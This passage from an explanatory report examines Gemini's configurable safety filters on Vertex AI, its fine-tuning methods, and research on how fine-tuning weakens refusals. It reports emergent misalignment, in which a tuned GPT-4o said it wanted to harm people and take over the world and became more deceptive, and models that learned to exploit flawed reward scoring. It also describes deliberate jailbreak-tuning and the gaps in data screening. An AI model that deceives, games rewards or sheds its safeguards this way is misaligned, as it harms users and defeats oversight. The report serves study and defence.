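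None of this documents an always-on classifier on Vertex AI for weapons or cyber attacks. Google probably runs one for its most capable models, since it would be strange to build safeguards against severe misuse and leave them out of the service that large businesses use. But a customer who switches off the dangerous-content filter can't learn from Google Cloud's filter guide whether another classifier still checks for weapons instructions, or whether it would block an answer or only report it.

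### Reasons to leave the filters off

Many businesses have good reasons not to use the filters. The clearest example is content moderation, in which Gemini judges whether users' posts break a company's rules. If Gemini explains that a post is hateful and quotes the worst part, the hate speech filter may block the explanation. In *Gemini for safety filtering and content moderation*, Google therefore tells customers to turn off the built-in filters for this work. The filter for child sexual abuse material stays on, and Google warns customers not to use Gemini to detect such images, because the filter will flag them as prohibited content before the model can assess them.

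Medical and fiction applications may also need looser filters. A clinic's assistant may need to discuss sexual health or a drug overdose in plain language, and a filter that doesn't account for the medical setting might block accurate advice. Google gives video game dialogue as a case where a developer may want to allow more content that the filter rates as dangerous. In most of these cases a business needs to loosen only one or two filters, so a game with violent dialogue can still block hate speech.

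However, these businesses could have turned the filters off themselves if Google had left them on. The objection to the current default concerns companies that never chose any settings. Fngi points out that they had medium-level filtering on older Gemini models and lose it when they upgrade to Gemini 2.5 or 3. Fngi calls this a major risk for customer service and content generation, and argues that most teams easily overlook the change. Fngi offers no survey to support this, but it is plausible because the filtering can stop without any change to a company's own code.

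Google says the extra filters are off "due to the model's inherent safety" and that Gemini's default behaviour suits most uses. That is reasonable if the model reliably refuses harmful requests, since filters also block harmless answers and annoy users. It is harder to reconcile with Google Cloud's own advice, which recommends the configurable filters as "a base level of safety for user facing applications or agents". A bank launching a public chatbot has to find and follow this advice, and a small company with no safety specialist may never do so.

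The argument is even weaker for a model that a customer has fine-tuned, because it depends on the model's refusals, and tuning may have weakened them. In that case, the customer has to know to turn the filters on.

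## How customers fine-tune Gemini and which models they can tune

Unlike a filter setting, fine-tuning changes how Gemini itself answers. Most businesses want it for modest purposes, such as sorting complaints into their own categories or writing chat summaries that replace each speaker's name with a label like "#Person1". Written instructions may not produce such a format reliably, but tuning on a few hundred examples often will. Google Cloud advises customers to start with prompting and to tune only if they need better performance or keep seeing the same errors.

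### A tuning job from start to finish

Suppose a bank wants its support assistant to answer in the bank's style. It first builds a dataset of examples, each pairing a customer's question with the answer the bank wants. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples, in a text file with one example per line. The bank uploads the file to Google's online storage, then chooses a base model and a region. It can also supply a validation set, a second group of examples that Google uses only to check progress.

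The bank can then adjust three settings:

- **Epochs** are complete passes through the dataset. With too many, the model may memorise the examples instead of learning the general pattern.
- **Adapter size** determines how many new parameters the job trains. A larger adapter can learn more complex tasks, but it needs more data and time.
- **The learning rate multiplier** controls how far each update moves those parameters. A higher value speeds up learning, and a lower one helps to avoid memorisation.

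Google recommends leaving all three at their defaults for a first job. It charges for the number of tokens in the dataset multiplied by the number of epochs, so training on 500 examples of 1,000 tokens each for three epochs would be billed as 1.5 million tokens.

During training, Vertex AI compares the tokens the model predicts with the bank's preferred answer and adjusts the adapter to make that answer more likely. After each epoch, it saves a checkpoint, a usable snapshot of the tuned model, unless the bank asks for only the last one. Each checkpoint gets its own endpoint, an address where the bank's software can send requests. One job can therefore produce several tuned models for the bank to compare, and the bank calls them the same way it calls ordinary Gemini.

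Google's standard metrics during a tuning job are the model's error on the examples and the share of tokens it predicts correctly. Neither measures safety, so a tuned model could match the bank's answers almost perfectly and still answer some requests it used to refuse. The bank can add an automatic evaluation with its own metrics, but Google's sample code includes only a fluency score, and the guide does not describe any test of refusals.

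### How an adapter changes the model

Models like Gemini do much of their work by multiplying lists of numbers by large grids of weights, called matrices. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which is expensive. Google Cloud tunes Gemini with adapters instead, and for reinforcement tuning it specifies a type called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. The other methods very probably use it too. LoRA leaves an original matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A. The tuned model behaves as if W had become W′:

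W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is small. Google's "adapter size" is almost certainly r. In December 2025, Google Cloud offered sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but up to 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Gemini's dimensions are not public, so the following numbers are only illustrative. A semicolon separates the rows of each matrix.

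- W = [2 0; 1 3]
- B = [1; 2] and A = [0.5 −1], so r = 1
- BA = [0.5 −1; 1 −2]
- W′ = W + BA = [2.5 −1; 2 1]

If the input is (1, 1), the original matrix W gives (2, 4) and the tuned matrix W′ gives (1.5, 3). Google can get the same result without building W′. A turns the input into −0.5, B turns that into (−0.5, −1), and adding this to W's output of (2, 4) gives (1.5, 3). The same base weights can therefore serve many customers, each with a different adapter, and removing the adapter restores the original model.

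In this tiny example, B and A together have as many numbers as W, so LoRA doesn't reduce how many must be trained. With larger matrices, it can reduce them greatly. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 weights, but with r = 8, B and A together have only 65,536, about 0.4% as many. The rank limits how varied the changes to W can be, but not how large they are, so a small adapter can still change the model's behaviour a lot.

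### What each tuning method teaches

**Supervised tuning** teaches the model by example, as in the bank's job. It suits tasks with a clear right answer or a fixed style, such as classification or extracting names from documents. It could weaken refusals if the examples show the model complying with requests it would normally refuse, and perhaps even if the examples are harmless. It can also add knowledge and skill, but the customer has to supply the answers, so someone who wanted to teach Gemini to design a weapon this way would already need a good set of weapon designs.

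**Preference tuning** uses a dataset in which each prompt has two responses, one preferred and one not, according to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*. Training makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely. Google strongly recommends supervised tuning on the preferred responses first. Preference tuning works well for qualities that are hard to define, such as a helpful tone. It is also an unusually direct way to remove refusals, because a customer can mark the refusal as the worse response every time. It is less suited to making the model more capable, because the customer has to provide both responses.

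A business could have ordinary reasons to fine-tune Gemini to refuse less often. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), a model card (a short public summary of a model's design and test results), reports that unjustified refusals rose by 5.32 percentage points from the previous version. A clinic whose assistant keeps refusing legitimate medical questions has a good reason to train it to answer them, but the training may also reduce justified refusals.

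**Reinforcement tuning** trains the model by trial and error. The customer doesn't have to write the answers, only supply prompts and a scoring system that rates each response between −1 and 1. A score can come from a comparison with a known answer, another Gemini model acting as a judge, Python code that Google runs in an isolated environment, or a program that the customer hosts on Google Cloud. Customers can combine up to 16 scores with different weights. Google says a few dozen to a few hundred prompts are often enough.

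This method could weaken refusals by accident. If the bank gives 80% of the weight to whether an answer solves the user's problem and 20% to politeness, a polite refusal might score −1 for the first and 1 for the second, for a total of −0.6. A blunt but useful answer might score 1 and 0, for a total of 0.8. If the training prompts include some that Gemini tends to refuse, it will learn to refuse them less.

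Reinforcement tuning also has the most potential to add a dangerous skill, because the customer only needs to recognise success. For example, the security firm that rewards Gemini for exploiting software flaws would not need to supply any working attacks. The model must still succeed sometimes during training, since it gets no useful signal if it always fails. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes the reward functions as "self-defined" and lists no restrictions on what they may reward, though Google's general use policies still apply.

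**Distillation** trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", as Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* explains. It can pass on some of the teacher's ability at a lower running cost. The student also learns the teacher's refusals, but only if the training data includes them, so a company that distils only routine work gives the student no further training in refusing. Google opened a Gemini Distillation Service on 8 May 2026 to customers who request early access, but did not name the teacher or student models in its announcement.

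Customers can also combine methods through continuous tuning, which starts a new job from an earlier tuned model or checkpoint. For example, they can use supervised tuning to teach a format and then reinforcement tuning to improve the reasoning. The changes from each round can add up, so a test of refusals after the first round is weak evidence of how the model will behave after the third.

### Why Google advises minimal thinking

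Recent Gemini models can reason in writing before they answer, which Google calls thinking. Google Cloud recommends turning thinking off or setting it to the minimum for tasks on which a customer has used supervised tuning. The tuning examples contain questions and final answers but no reasoning, so the model learns to answer directly. Thinking then adds cost and may not improve the answer. The advice doesn't apply to reinforcement tuning, which can also train the reasoning and lets customers choose between minimal and high thinking.

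The advice makes sense for a bank that wants quick, consistent answers, but it may make the model less safe. Google says it can monitor a model's written reasoning under the Framework, and a model that barely thinks produces little of it. Such a model may also be less likely to detect that a request is harmful, although Google's tuning guide doesn't address this. A customer could check by running the same harmful test prompts at two thinking levels.

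### Which models customers can tune

In December 2025, Google Cloud listed Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash-Lite as available for supervised tuning, along with two Gemini 2.0 models. It discontinued the 2.0 models on 1 June 2026.

Google Cloud opened a limited preview of supervised tuning for the Gemini 3 series on 20 May 2026, starting with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and added Gemini 3.5 Flash on 22 June. On 19 October, it made supervised tuning generally available for both models and for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini 3.8 Flash followed on 20 November.

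Reinforcement tuning is less widely available. Google Cloud released it in preview for Gemini 3.5 Flash on 15 June 2026, and its guide now also lists Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. At first, customers could run reinforcement tuning jobs only through code, but since September they have also been able to use the web console. Google Cloud did not announce preference tuning for any Gemini 3 model in its release notes from May to November.

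No Gemini 4 model appears to be tunable. The release notes through 23 November announce no tuning for these models, though Google may have private arrangements with some customers. Google Cloud released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October, Carbon on 10 November, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November. The announcements for Hydrogen and Neon detail features and ways to pay, including reserved capacity, but don't mention tuning.

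### How the tunable models performed under the Framework

Google DeepMind reports Framework results in its model cards. Besides the tracked and critical capability levels, it uses alert thresholds, which a model can reach without reaching the capability level itself.

| Model | Supervised tuning | Reinforcement tuning | Framework result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Generally available since 19 October 2026 | Preview | Very probably below every critical level, since its stronger successor is |
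| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Generally available since 19 October 2026 | Not announced | Unlikely to reach any critical level |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Generally available since 19 October 2026 | Preview since 15 June 2026 | Unlikely to reach any critical level; below the cyber level in extra tests |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generally available since 20 November 2026 | Not announced | Unlikely to reach any tracked or critical level |
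| Gemini 4 models | Not announced | Not announced | Not given in Google Cloud's release notes |

The word "unlikely" appears so often because Google did not carry out a full Framework assessment of every model. For Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, it relied on results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a more capable model at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber attacks but not the critical level, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' policies. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that Google therefore ran additional cyber tests on 3.5 Flash, which stayed below the critical level.

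The cards for 3.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite give no results for tracked levels. Google assessed 3.1 Pro in February 2026, before it added those levels to the Framework. These gaps probably matter little, because Gemini 3.7 Flash, a later and stronger model, did not reach a tracked level.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) bases its conclusion on the results for 3.7 Flash, on the grounds that the newer model has no "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" in the areas the Framework covers. But 3.7 Flash had reached two alert thresholds, one for cyber attacks and one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

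Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that experts who sought dangerous CBRN help from the model gained a modest advantage over searching the web. Some of them obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios tested. Google still placed the model below the critical level because the average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it explicitly to get certain details.

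That second reason is weaker for a tuned model. A customer could train 3.8 Flash to give details unprompted that the base model gives only under expert questioning, and a less skilled person could then use the tuned model. The risk is limited because someone with expertise would have to write the training examples, and Google has updated its safeguards against CBRN and cyber misuse, some of which may work outside the model. But Google doesn't say in the card whether its testers fine-tuned the model. If they didn't, a tuned 3.8 Flash may be closer to the critical level than 3.7 Flash was.

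None of the model cards for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.7 Flash or 3.8 Flash mentions tuning by customers. An AI governance expert raised a related concern in 2025, after Google said it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Fortune reported that he worried Google might stop publishing separate results for its own fine-tuned models, which can behave very differently from the models they come from. The concern is stronger for customers' versions, because when a company tunes 3.8 Flash, the nearest full assessment is of a different model, 3.7 Flash.

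Google has also shown that further training can make 3.8 Flash sensitive enough to restrict. In September it released Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which Google Cloud describes as a version with additional training for cybersecurity, and it lets only approved customers use it. Two months later it opened the ordinary 3.8 Flash to supervised tuning. A customer is unlikely to match the Cyber version with a small adapter and a few hundred examples. Google may restrict the Cyber version because it refuses less rather than because it is more skilled, but a customer's tuning could produce either change to some degree.

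### Google's strongest models

Google gives no reason in its release notes, tuning guides or these model cards for leaving its strongest models off the list. A customer with tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in a live product asked on Google's developer forum when Gemini 3.1 Pro would support tuning (*When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*). The customer expected 2.5 Pro to shut down on 17 June 2026 and had no tunable Pro model to move to. Google's release notes through 23 November do not announce tuning for 3.1 Pro.

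Google may be limiting which models customers can tune for safety reasons. All the Gemini 3 models that customers can tune are from the cheaper Flash and Flash-Lite lines, and Google considers the ones it has reported on unlikely to reach a critical level. If Google is withholding tuning from more dangerous models, it is following a stricter rule than any in the Framework.

But there are more ordinary explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro was still in preview in November, and Google may not want to support tuning on a model it hasn't finished. Larger models cost more to tune and run, and fewer customers may want to pay for that. Google Cloud already charges 1.5 times the base price for requests to tuned Gemini 3 models. Google also tends to add tuning well after a model's release. Supervised tuning came 79 days after general release for 3.8 Flash and 90 days after for 3.5 Flash-Lite. By 23 November,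 Gemini 4 Argon had been out for only 41 days.

Google earlier let customers tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from its top line, which also counts against a fixed rule. The ordinary explanations seem sufficient for now, but they would be less convincing if Google allowed tuning of Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Neon but still not of Argon and Carbon a year after their release.

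## Whether safety training survives fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can damage a model's safety training in three ways. Training on harmless data can accidentally make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. Training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Someone can also remove the safeguards on purpose. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, found that this was possible with Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 models tuned through Vertex AI. Most businesses have more reason to worry about the first two, because neither requires bad intentions.

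### Harmless data and weaker refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues reported that even harmless training data could accidentally weaken refusals in early chat models such as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They suggested that a model might forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful might conflict with training it to be harmless.

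The largest recent test, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), is much more informative about current models. The researchers made 138 tuned versions of eight open models, whose weights anyone can download. Each run used 1,600 examples from one of five harmless public datasets. In 120 runs they trained LoRA adapters, as Google very probably does for Gemini, and in the other 18 they changed all the weights. They sent each tuned model 288 harmful requests, and another AI model judged whether it complied. In 84 of the 138 versions, compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points, the researchers' threshold for counting refusals as weakened.

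The LoRA results varied a lot between models:

| Model | Harmful requests answered before tuning | Tuned versions with weakened refusals | Harmful requests answered by those versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 34–59% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 9 of 15 | 23–34% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 9 of 15 | 46–92% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 4 of 15 | 18–24% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 10 of 15 | 12–48% |
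| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 7 of 15 | 13–36% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 9 of 15 | 13–22% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 11–22% |

Changing all the weights weakened refusals more, and it did so in every model tuned this way. These models answered between 41% and 84% of the harmful requests.

The type of data mattered most. Three of the datasets paired varied instructions with direct answers, and training on them weakened refusals in 54 of 63 LoRA runs on the seven main models. The other two contained maths problems and medical questions, and training on them weakened refusals in only 3 of 42 runs, all three with OLMo-2-13B trained on maths. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, refused to explain how to rob a bank before fine-tuning. It answered after training on general instructions but still refused after the same amount of training on maths. If Gemini behaves similarly, a bank that trains it to sort complaints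 into categories runs less risk of weakening its refusals than one that trains it to write full, helpful replies.

The few hundred examples that Google recommends may be enough to weaken refusals. In the runs that ended with weaker refusals, compliance typically rose by 22 points in total, 9 of them within the first 200 examples. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that refusals could collapse after 100 harmless examples while the models' general abilities declined only mildly. A business that tests only whether its tuned model does its job could therefore miss the weakened refusals. LoRA gave some protection early on, but less as tuning increased.

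Whether safety training survives fine-tuning also depends partly on chance. Cao and colleagues ran each combination of model and dataset three times, changing only the random seed, and the results differed by up to 26 points. In 4 of the 40 combinations, refusals weakened in some runs but not in others. A business that retrains its assistant every month on similar data can't assume that last month's safety test results still apply.

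Other studies disagree about the size of the effect and about which data is safe. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that tuning without any harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 11.7% to 21.3% in Mistral 7B, but only from 2.4% to 4.7% in Qwen 7B. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that tuning on a maths dataset substantially damaged the safety of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, although the same dataset left Llama's refusals intact in Cao and colleagues' test. Differences in the training settings or the safety tests may explain the conflicting results. A business should therefore test its tuned model for safety even if its data is narrow and technical.

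### Why refusals weaken

If a tuned model had forgotten which requests are harmful, its internal activity should no longer distinguish them from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues checked this with probes, like those Google has studied for detecting harmful prompts to Gemini. They trained probes on each original model and applied them unchanged to its tuned versions. They measured how well a probe separated the two kinds of request with this formula:

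d′ = (mean score for harmful requests − mean score for harmless requests) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Dividing the tuned model's d′ by the original model's gives the share of the separation that remains after tuning. A result of 1 means the probe works as well as before.

The researchers took this measurement at two points in the text. The result at the last token of the user's request was between 0.97 and 1.13 in every tuned model, including one that answered 92% of harmful requests. The last token before the answer is a formatting marker that shows where the model's turn begins. The typical result there was 0.87 in models whose refusals had persisted, but 0.38 in models whose refusals had weakened.

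For example, if harmful requests originally score 1 on average, harmless ones score 0, and the standard deviation is 0.2, then d′ is 5. In a typical model with weakened refusals, the gap between the averages shrank to 0.53 of its original size and the standard deviation grew by a factor of 1.3. In this example, d′ would fall to 0.53 ÷ 0.26, or about 2, which is roughly 40% of its original value.

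The tuned models therefore still detected that a request was harmful, but this had less influence when they began to answer. A plausible reason is that general instruction data consists almost entirely of requests followed by direct answers. It teaches a model to answer at once, whereas safety training works largely by changing how an answer begins.

Using a different approach, Guo and colleagues similarly argue that tuning disrupts a narrow pathway that turns a model's recognition of harm into a refusal. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that process sound. These findings don't prove that the change Cao and colleagues measured causes the weaker refusals, since a probe can find information that the model doesn't use.

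The finding could still help Google, because a probe applied to the request might keep working after a customer tunes the model on harmless data. The probe might also need recalibrating, because Cao and colleagues' probes were less accurate on requests from unfamiliar sources and, after tuning, separated harmful from harmless requests from those sources less clearly.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, became broadly misaligned after they fine-tuned it on insecure code. When asked about unrelated subjects, it said it was willing to harm people and wanted to take over the world. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the best-known figure, a misalignment rate of 20%, comes from eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in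 advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code, to subtract the effects of fine-tuning in general. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another AI model scored the results. GPT-4o became misaligned again, most clearly on a test of deception, where its rate rose by 23.1 percentage points. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both of two runs. Both have more than 200 billion parameters, but size alone doesn't explain the result, because the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 is just as large and became misaligned in only one run. Google doesn't publish the size of Gemini models, so it is hard to say whether they resemble the larger or the smaller open models.

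The misalignment usually appeared late in training. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the coding task before it began, so stopping early would have avoided most of the harm with little loss of task performance. Vertex AI offers limited help with early stopping because it saves a checkpoint only after each full pass through the data, and Schreiber and Goldstein's models became misaligned during their first pass. Lowering the learning rate is easier for a Gemini customer. On GPT-4o, a much lower rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

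Training a model on bad advice can have the same effect as training it on insecure code, which few businesses would do deliberately. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its misalignment rate from 0 to 40.7%. A bank's old chat logs may contain some reckless advice, though a few bad answers among hundreds of good ones would presumably do much less damage.

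Starting with a better-behaved model may not help. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models. One was initially trained on extra material about well-behaved AI and misbehaved less before tuning. All four became misaligned after tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or material about extreme sports.

Reinforcement tuning may carry a similar risk. Schreiber and Goldstein cite 2025 work by Taylor and colleagues in which models that learned to exploit flaws in a scoring system became misaligned, even though the training content was harmless. A Vertex AI customer could easily write a scoring system with such flaws.

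The percentages in these studies are hard to compare. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that misalignment rates depend heavily on the questions, the judge and the scoring cutoff, and that a test may count lost ability as bad intent. Across 8 open models and 13 training datasets, they found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. A bank would therefore learn more from testing for specific problems, such as deceiving customers, than from a single score.

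### Evidence from Gemini

None of the studies of accidental erosion or emergent misalignment described above tested Gemini. The nearest substitute is Gemma, Google's family of open models. In Cao and colleagues' test, fine-tuning weakened refusals in fewer versions of Gemma-3-12B than of any other model tested, but Google may train Gemini's refusals differently.

Two other studies did tune Gemini, but neither measured safety. *FineTuneBench* (2024) tried to teach Gemini models new facts, but they answered at most 5% of the questions correctly, even after 30 passes through the data. When asked about fictional people from the training data, they mostly kept replying that no such person was known. This suggests that tuning could do little to change the behavior of the Gemini models of that time.

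Gemini 2.5 Flash, a later model, was easier to change. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) describes tuning it on people's decisions about when to make an exception to a rule, with 303 yes-or-no answers for each scenario. Tuning reduced the average gap between the model's refusal rate and people's from 37.4 percentage points to 16.2. This shows that a few hundred short examples can change how readily Gemini refuses, although the model was refusing to bend a rule, not to help with something dangerous.

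Google could settle the question for the models it now sells by tuning Gemini 3.8 Flash on a few ordinary datasets, such as support conversations and summaries, and publishing the refusal rates before and after.

### Screening the training data

A company that sells fine-tuning can check a customer's examples before training and reject harmful ones. Murphy and colleagues reported in July 2025 that OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock did this, but Vertex AI did not.

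There is no sign that Google has changed this since. Google Cloud's technical reference for tuning jobs, *REST Resource*, says that Vertex AI can drop an example for having too many tokens, too many images or an invalid image. The list doesn't mention harmful content, though it ends with "etc." Google Cloud also announced no screening in its release notes between 30 September and 23 November 2026, during which it made tuning of several Gemini 3 models generally available. Google may screen the data without announcing it, perhaps to avoid helping people get around the checks, but a customer has no reason to assume that it does.

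OpenAI's screening is visible to customers because it can stop a fine-tuning job. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message saying that the training file had too many examples that broke OpenAI's usage policies, or was an attempt to produce outputs that would break them. The user insists that the data was clean and says OpenAI's own moderation model had flagged none of it. If the user is right, the screening kept a legitimate customer from getting a tuned model, which is one reason a provider might hesitate to introduce it.

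Screening also misses many harmful examples. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* reports that the best screening model it tested let through 392 of 1,500 harmful questions. Training on those 392 raised the rate of harmful answers to between 20% and 50% in three small models, including Gemma 2B. Screening also failed to protect OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in Murphy and colleagues' study.

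Screening fine-tuning data does even less to prevent accidental erosion of safety training, because harmless data contains nothing to flag. Google appears not to screen this data, which leaves Gemini more exposed to deliberate misuse, but screening would not protect a bank that tunes Gemini on polite and accurate support conversations.

### Testing the tuned model

The most direct safeguard is to test each tuned model before anyone uses it. This would catch weaker refusals whatever caused them, provided the test included the right requests.

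Google Cloud offers an optional automatic evaluation, currently in preview, that uses metrics the customer chooses. Google's ready-made metrics include text quality and instruction following, and a model that has become too obedient might score higher on instruction following. OpenAI's screening, by contrast, is mandatory, and OpenAI sets the standard. However, it examines the training data, so a model tuned on data that passes could still have lost some of its refusals.

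Vertex AI lets customers write their own instructions for an AI judge, so a bank could build a better test by asking the judge to check whether the model refused. The bank would need to run a set of harmful requests on both the original and the tuned model to see what had changed. It should also include innocent requests that sound alarming, such as a question about how card fraud works, because a model that refuses those isn't very useful. Since results can vary between training runs, the bank should repeat the test for every new version and every checkpoint it plans to use.

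Google could do some of this for its customers with less computation. Cao and colleagues found that a probe trained on the original model could rank its tuned versions fairly well by how much their refusals had weakened, without generating any answers. Customers can't run such a probe because they can't access Gemini's internal activity, but Google can. It could run the same test requests through every tuned model and warn the customer if the probe suggested that refusals had weakened, without reading the customer's training data. It would have to calibrate the warning separately for each base model, because a reading that signalled serious damage in one model was normal in another.

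### Adding safety examples

Developers can also protect refusals during training. Guo and colleagues found that a few safety examples can restore refusals after tuning has weakened them, which fits the evidence that the model still recognises harm. A Vertex AI customer could similarly add some harmful requests, each paired with a good refusal, to the training data. Too many of these might make the assistant refuse legitimate questions, so the customer would have to test for that too.

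*RefusalGuard* proposes a fine-tuning method that preserves the internal structure behind refusals while the model learns a new task. When its developers tuned two models on maths problems, the method kept refusals much stronger than ordinary LoRA did, with competitive maths results.

A customer can't make this kind of change, because Google runs the training. Running it gives Google an advantage over companies that release open models. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *TamperBench* that defences applied during or after tuning require control over the tuning process, which a developer loses once it publishes the weights. Google keeps that control, so it could add safety examples to every tuning job, or repair an adapter before giving the customer access to it. Google's tuning guide and technical reference don't mention either measure.

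### Tamper-resistant training

A developer can also try to build a model whose safeguards survive whatever a customer does to it. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) sets out four conditions for success:

- **Resistance:** harmful training doesn't make the model harmful, or takes too long to be affordable.
- **Stability:** the model remains as good at harmless tasks as it was without the defence.
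- **Generalisation:** the defence also works against harmful data that the developer didn't have.
- **Trainability:** customers can still tune the model for harmless purposes.

The strictest version of resistance requires that f(M_t) ≤ φ for every t, where f measures how harmful a model is, M_t is the model after t steps of harmful training, and φ is the most harm the developer will accept. Trainability is optional in theory, but Google could hardly sell tuning without it.

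Existing methods fall far short of this. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering, some malicious and some harmless. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on how compliant, specific and convincing the answers were. They counted only versions that kept at least 90% of their original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model scored above 0.74 under the worst attack, including five that other researchers had specially hardened. Harmless tuning also raised the scores, but by less.

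They then applied seven defences to three models, and none resisted all the attacks. TAR, the defence with the clearest effect, reduced the average score after malicious tuning from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. An earlier version of that model, hardened by TAR's own developers, had already dropped from about 0.45 to 0.18 on the general test. TAR therefore did poorly on stability as well as resistance.

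Two results were more hopeful. The CRL method lowered the average score after harmless tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but made no difference against malicious tuning. A carefully adjusted version of another defence, Booster, lowered one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weak attack. These defences might therefore reduce accidents, even if they can't stop a determined attacker.

The benchmark also tests defences under harsher conditions than they would face on Vertex AI. The researchers assumed that an attacker had full access to the weights, and they tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack to find the most damaging one. A Gemini customer never receives the weights and can adjust only a few settings. Google could also combine a partial defence with screening and testing, whereas a developer who publishes a model's weights can't impose those checks on the people who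 download it.

### How far the results apply to today's Gemini

The most direct evidence about Gemini's safeguards comes from FAR.AI's tests of Gemini 2.0 models, which Google has since discontinued. Google may have made later models more resistant, but Murphy and colleagues found no industry-wide trend toward greater resistance, and some newer models were more vulnerable than older ones.

The open models in the newer studies are mostly small. Cao and colleagues tested no model above 32 billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues ran only preliminary tests on models above 8 billion, which were about as easy to tamper with as the smaller ones. Cao and colleagues didn't study reinforcement tuning, and they make no claims about models that reason before answering. Thinking at length might lead a Gemini model to refuse a harmful request that it would otherwise answer. But Google recommends little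 or no thinking after supervised tuning, which makes a typical tuned Gemini more like the models Cao and colleagues tested.

Refusal tests are also a poor measure of severe harm. Cao and colleagues' test requests include one for a list of tools that collect email addresses, which is far less dangerous than a request for help with a biological weapon. Their judge assessed at most the first 128 tokens of each answer, and a model can comply without giving useful help. When Hossain and colleagues dropped their requirement that a model keep its abilities, some versions looked very harmful but had become much less capable. In one case, accuracy on the general test fell from 59% to 18%. A tuned Gemini 3.8 Flash that answers harmful questions more often is therefore not necessarily more useful to a terrorist. The change is more worrying if the base model already has dangerous knowledge that its refusals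 were holding back. In that case, Google's reassessment test under the Framework would not require a new capability assessment.

Most of these studies also looked at models without the other protections that surround Gemini. Google Cloud's filters work outside the model, so there is no obvious reason tuning would disable them. *FineTuneBench* made sure the safety filters were off when it tested its tuned Gemini models, which suggests the filters could otherwise have acted on the answers. If a bank's tuned assistant answers some requests it used to refuse, turning on the dangerous-content filter is a quick and sensible precaution. It would do much less about emergent misalignment, because reckless investment tips and lies about fees fall outside the four categories the filters cover.

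## What dedicated capacity changes

A bank that has tuned Gemini for its support assistant may also want a guarantee that the model will respond when thousands of customers write at once. Google sells this guarantee as Provisioned Throughput. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Provisioned Throughput* describes it as a fixed-cost, fixed-term subscription that reserves throughput, the amount of text or other material a model can process in a given time. The bank chooses a model, a location and an amount, and pays for the full amount even if it uses less.

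Most customers start with pay-as-you-go, where they pay per token and compete for available capacity. Google serves requests from customers with reserved capacity first. Priority PayGo offers steadier performance than ordinary pay-as-you-go and requires no commitment. It costs 1.8 times the standard price on the Gemini 3 models that support it.

### A reserved share of a common service

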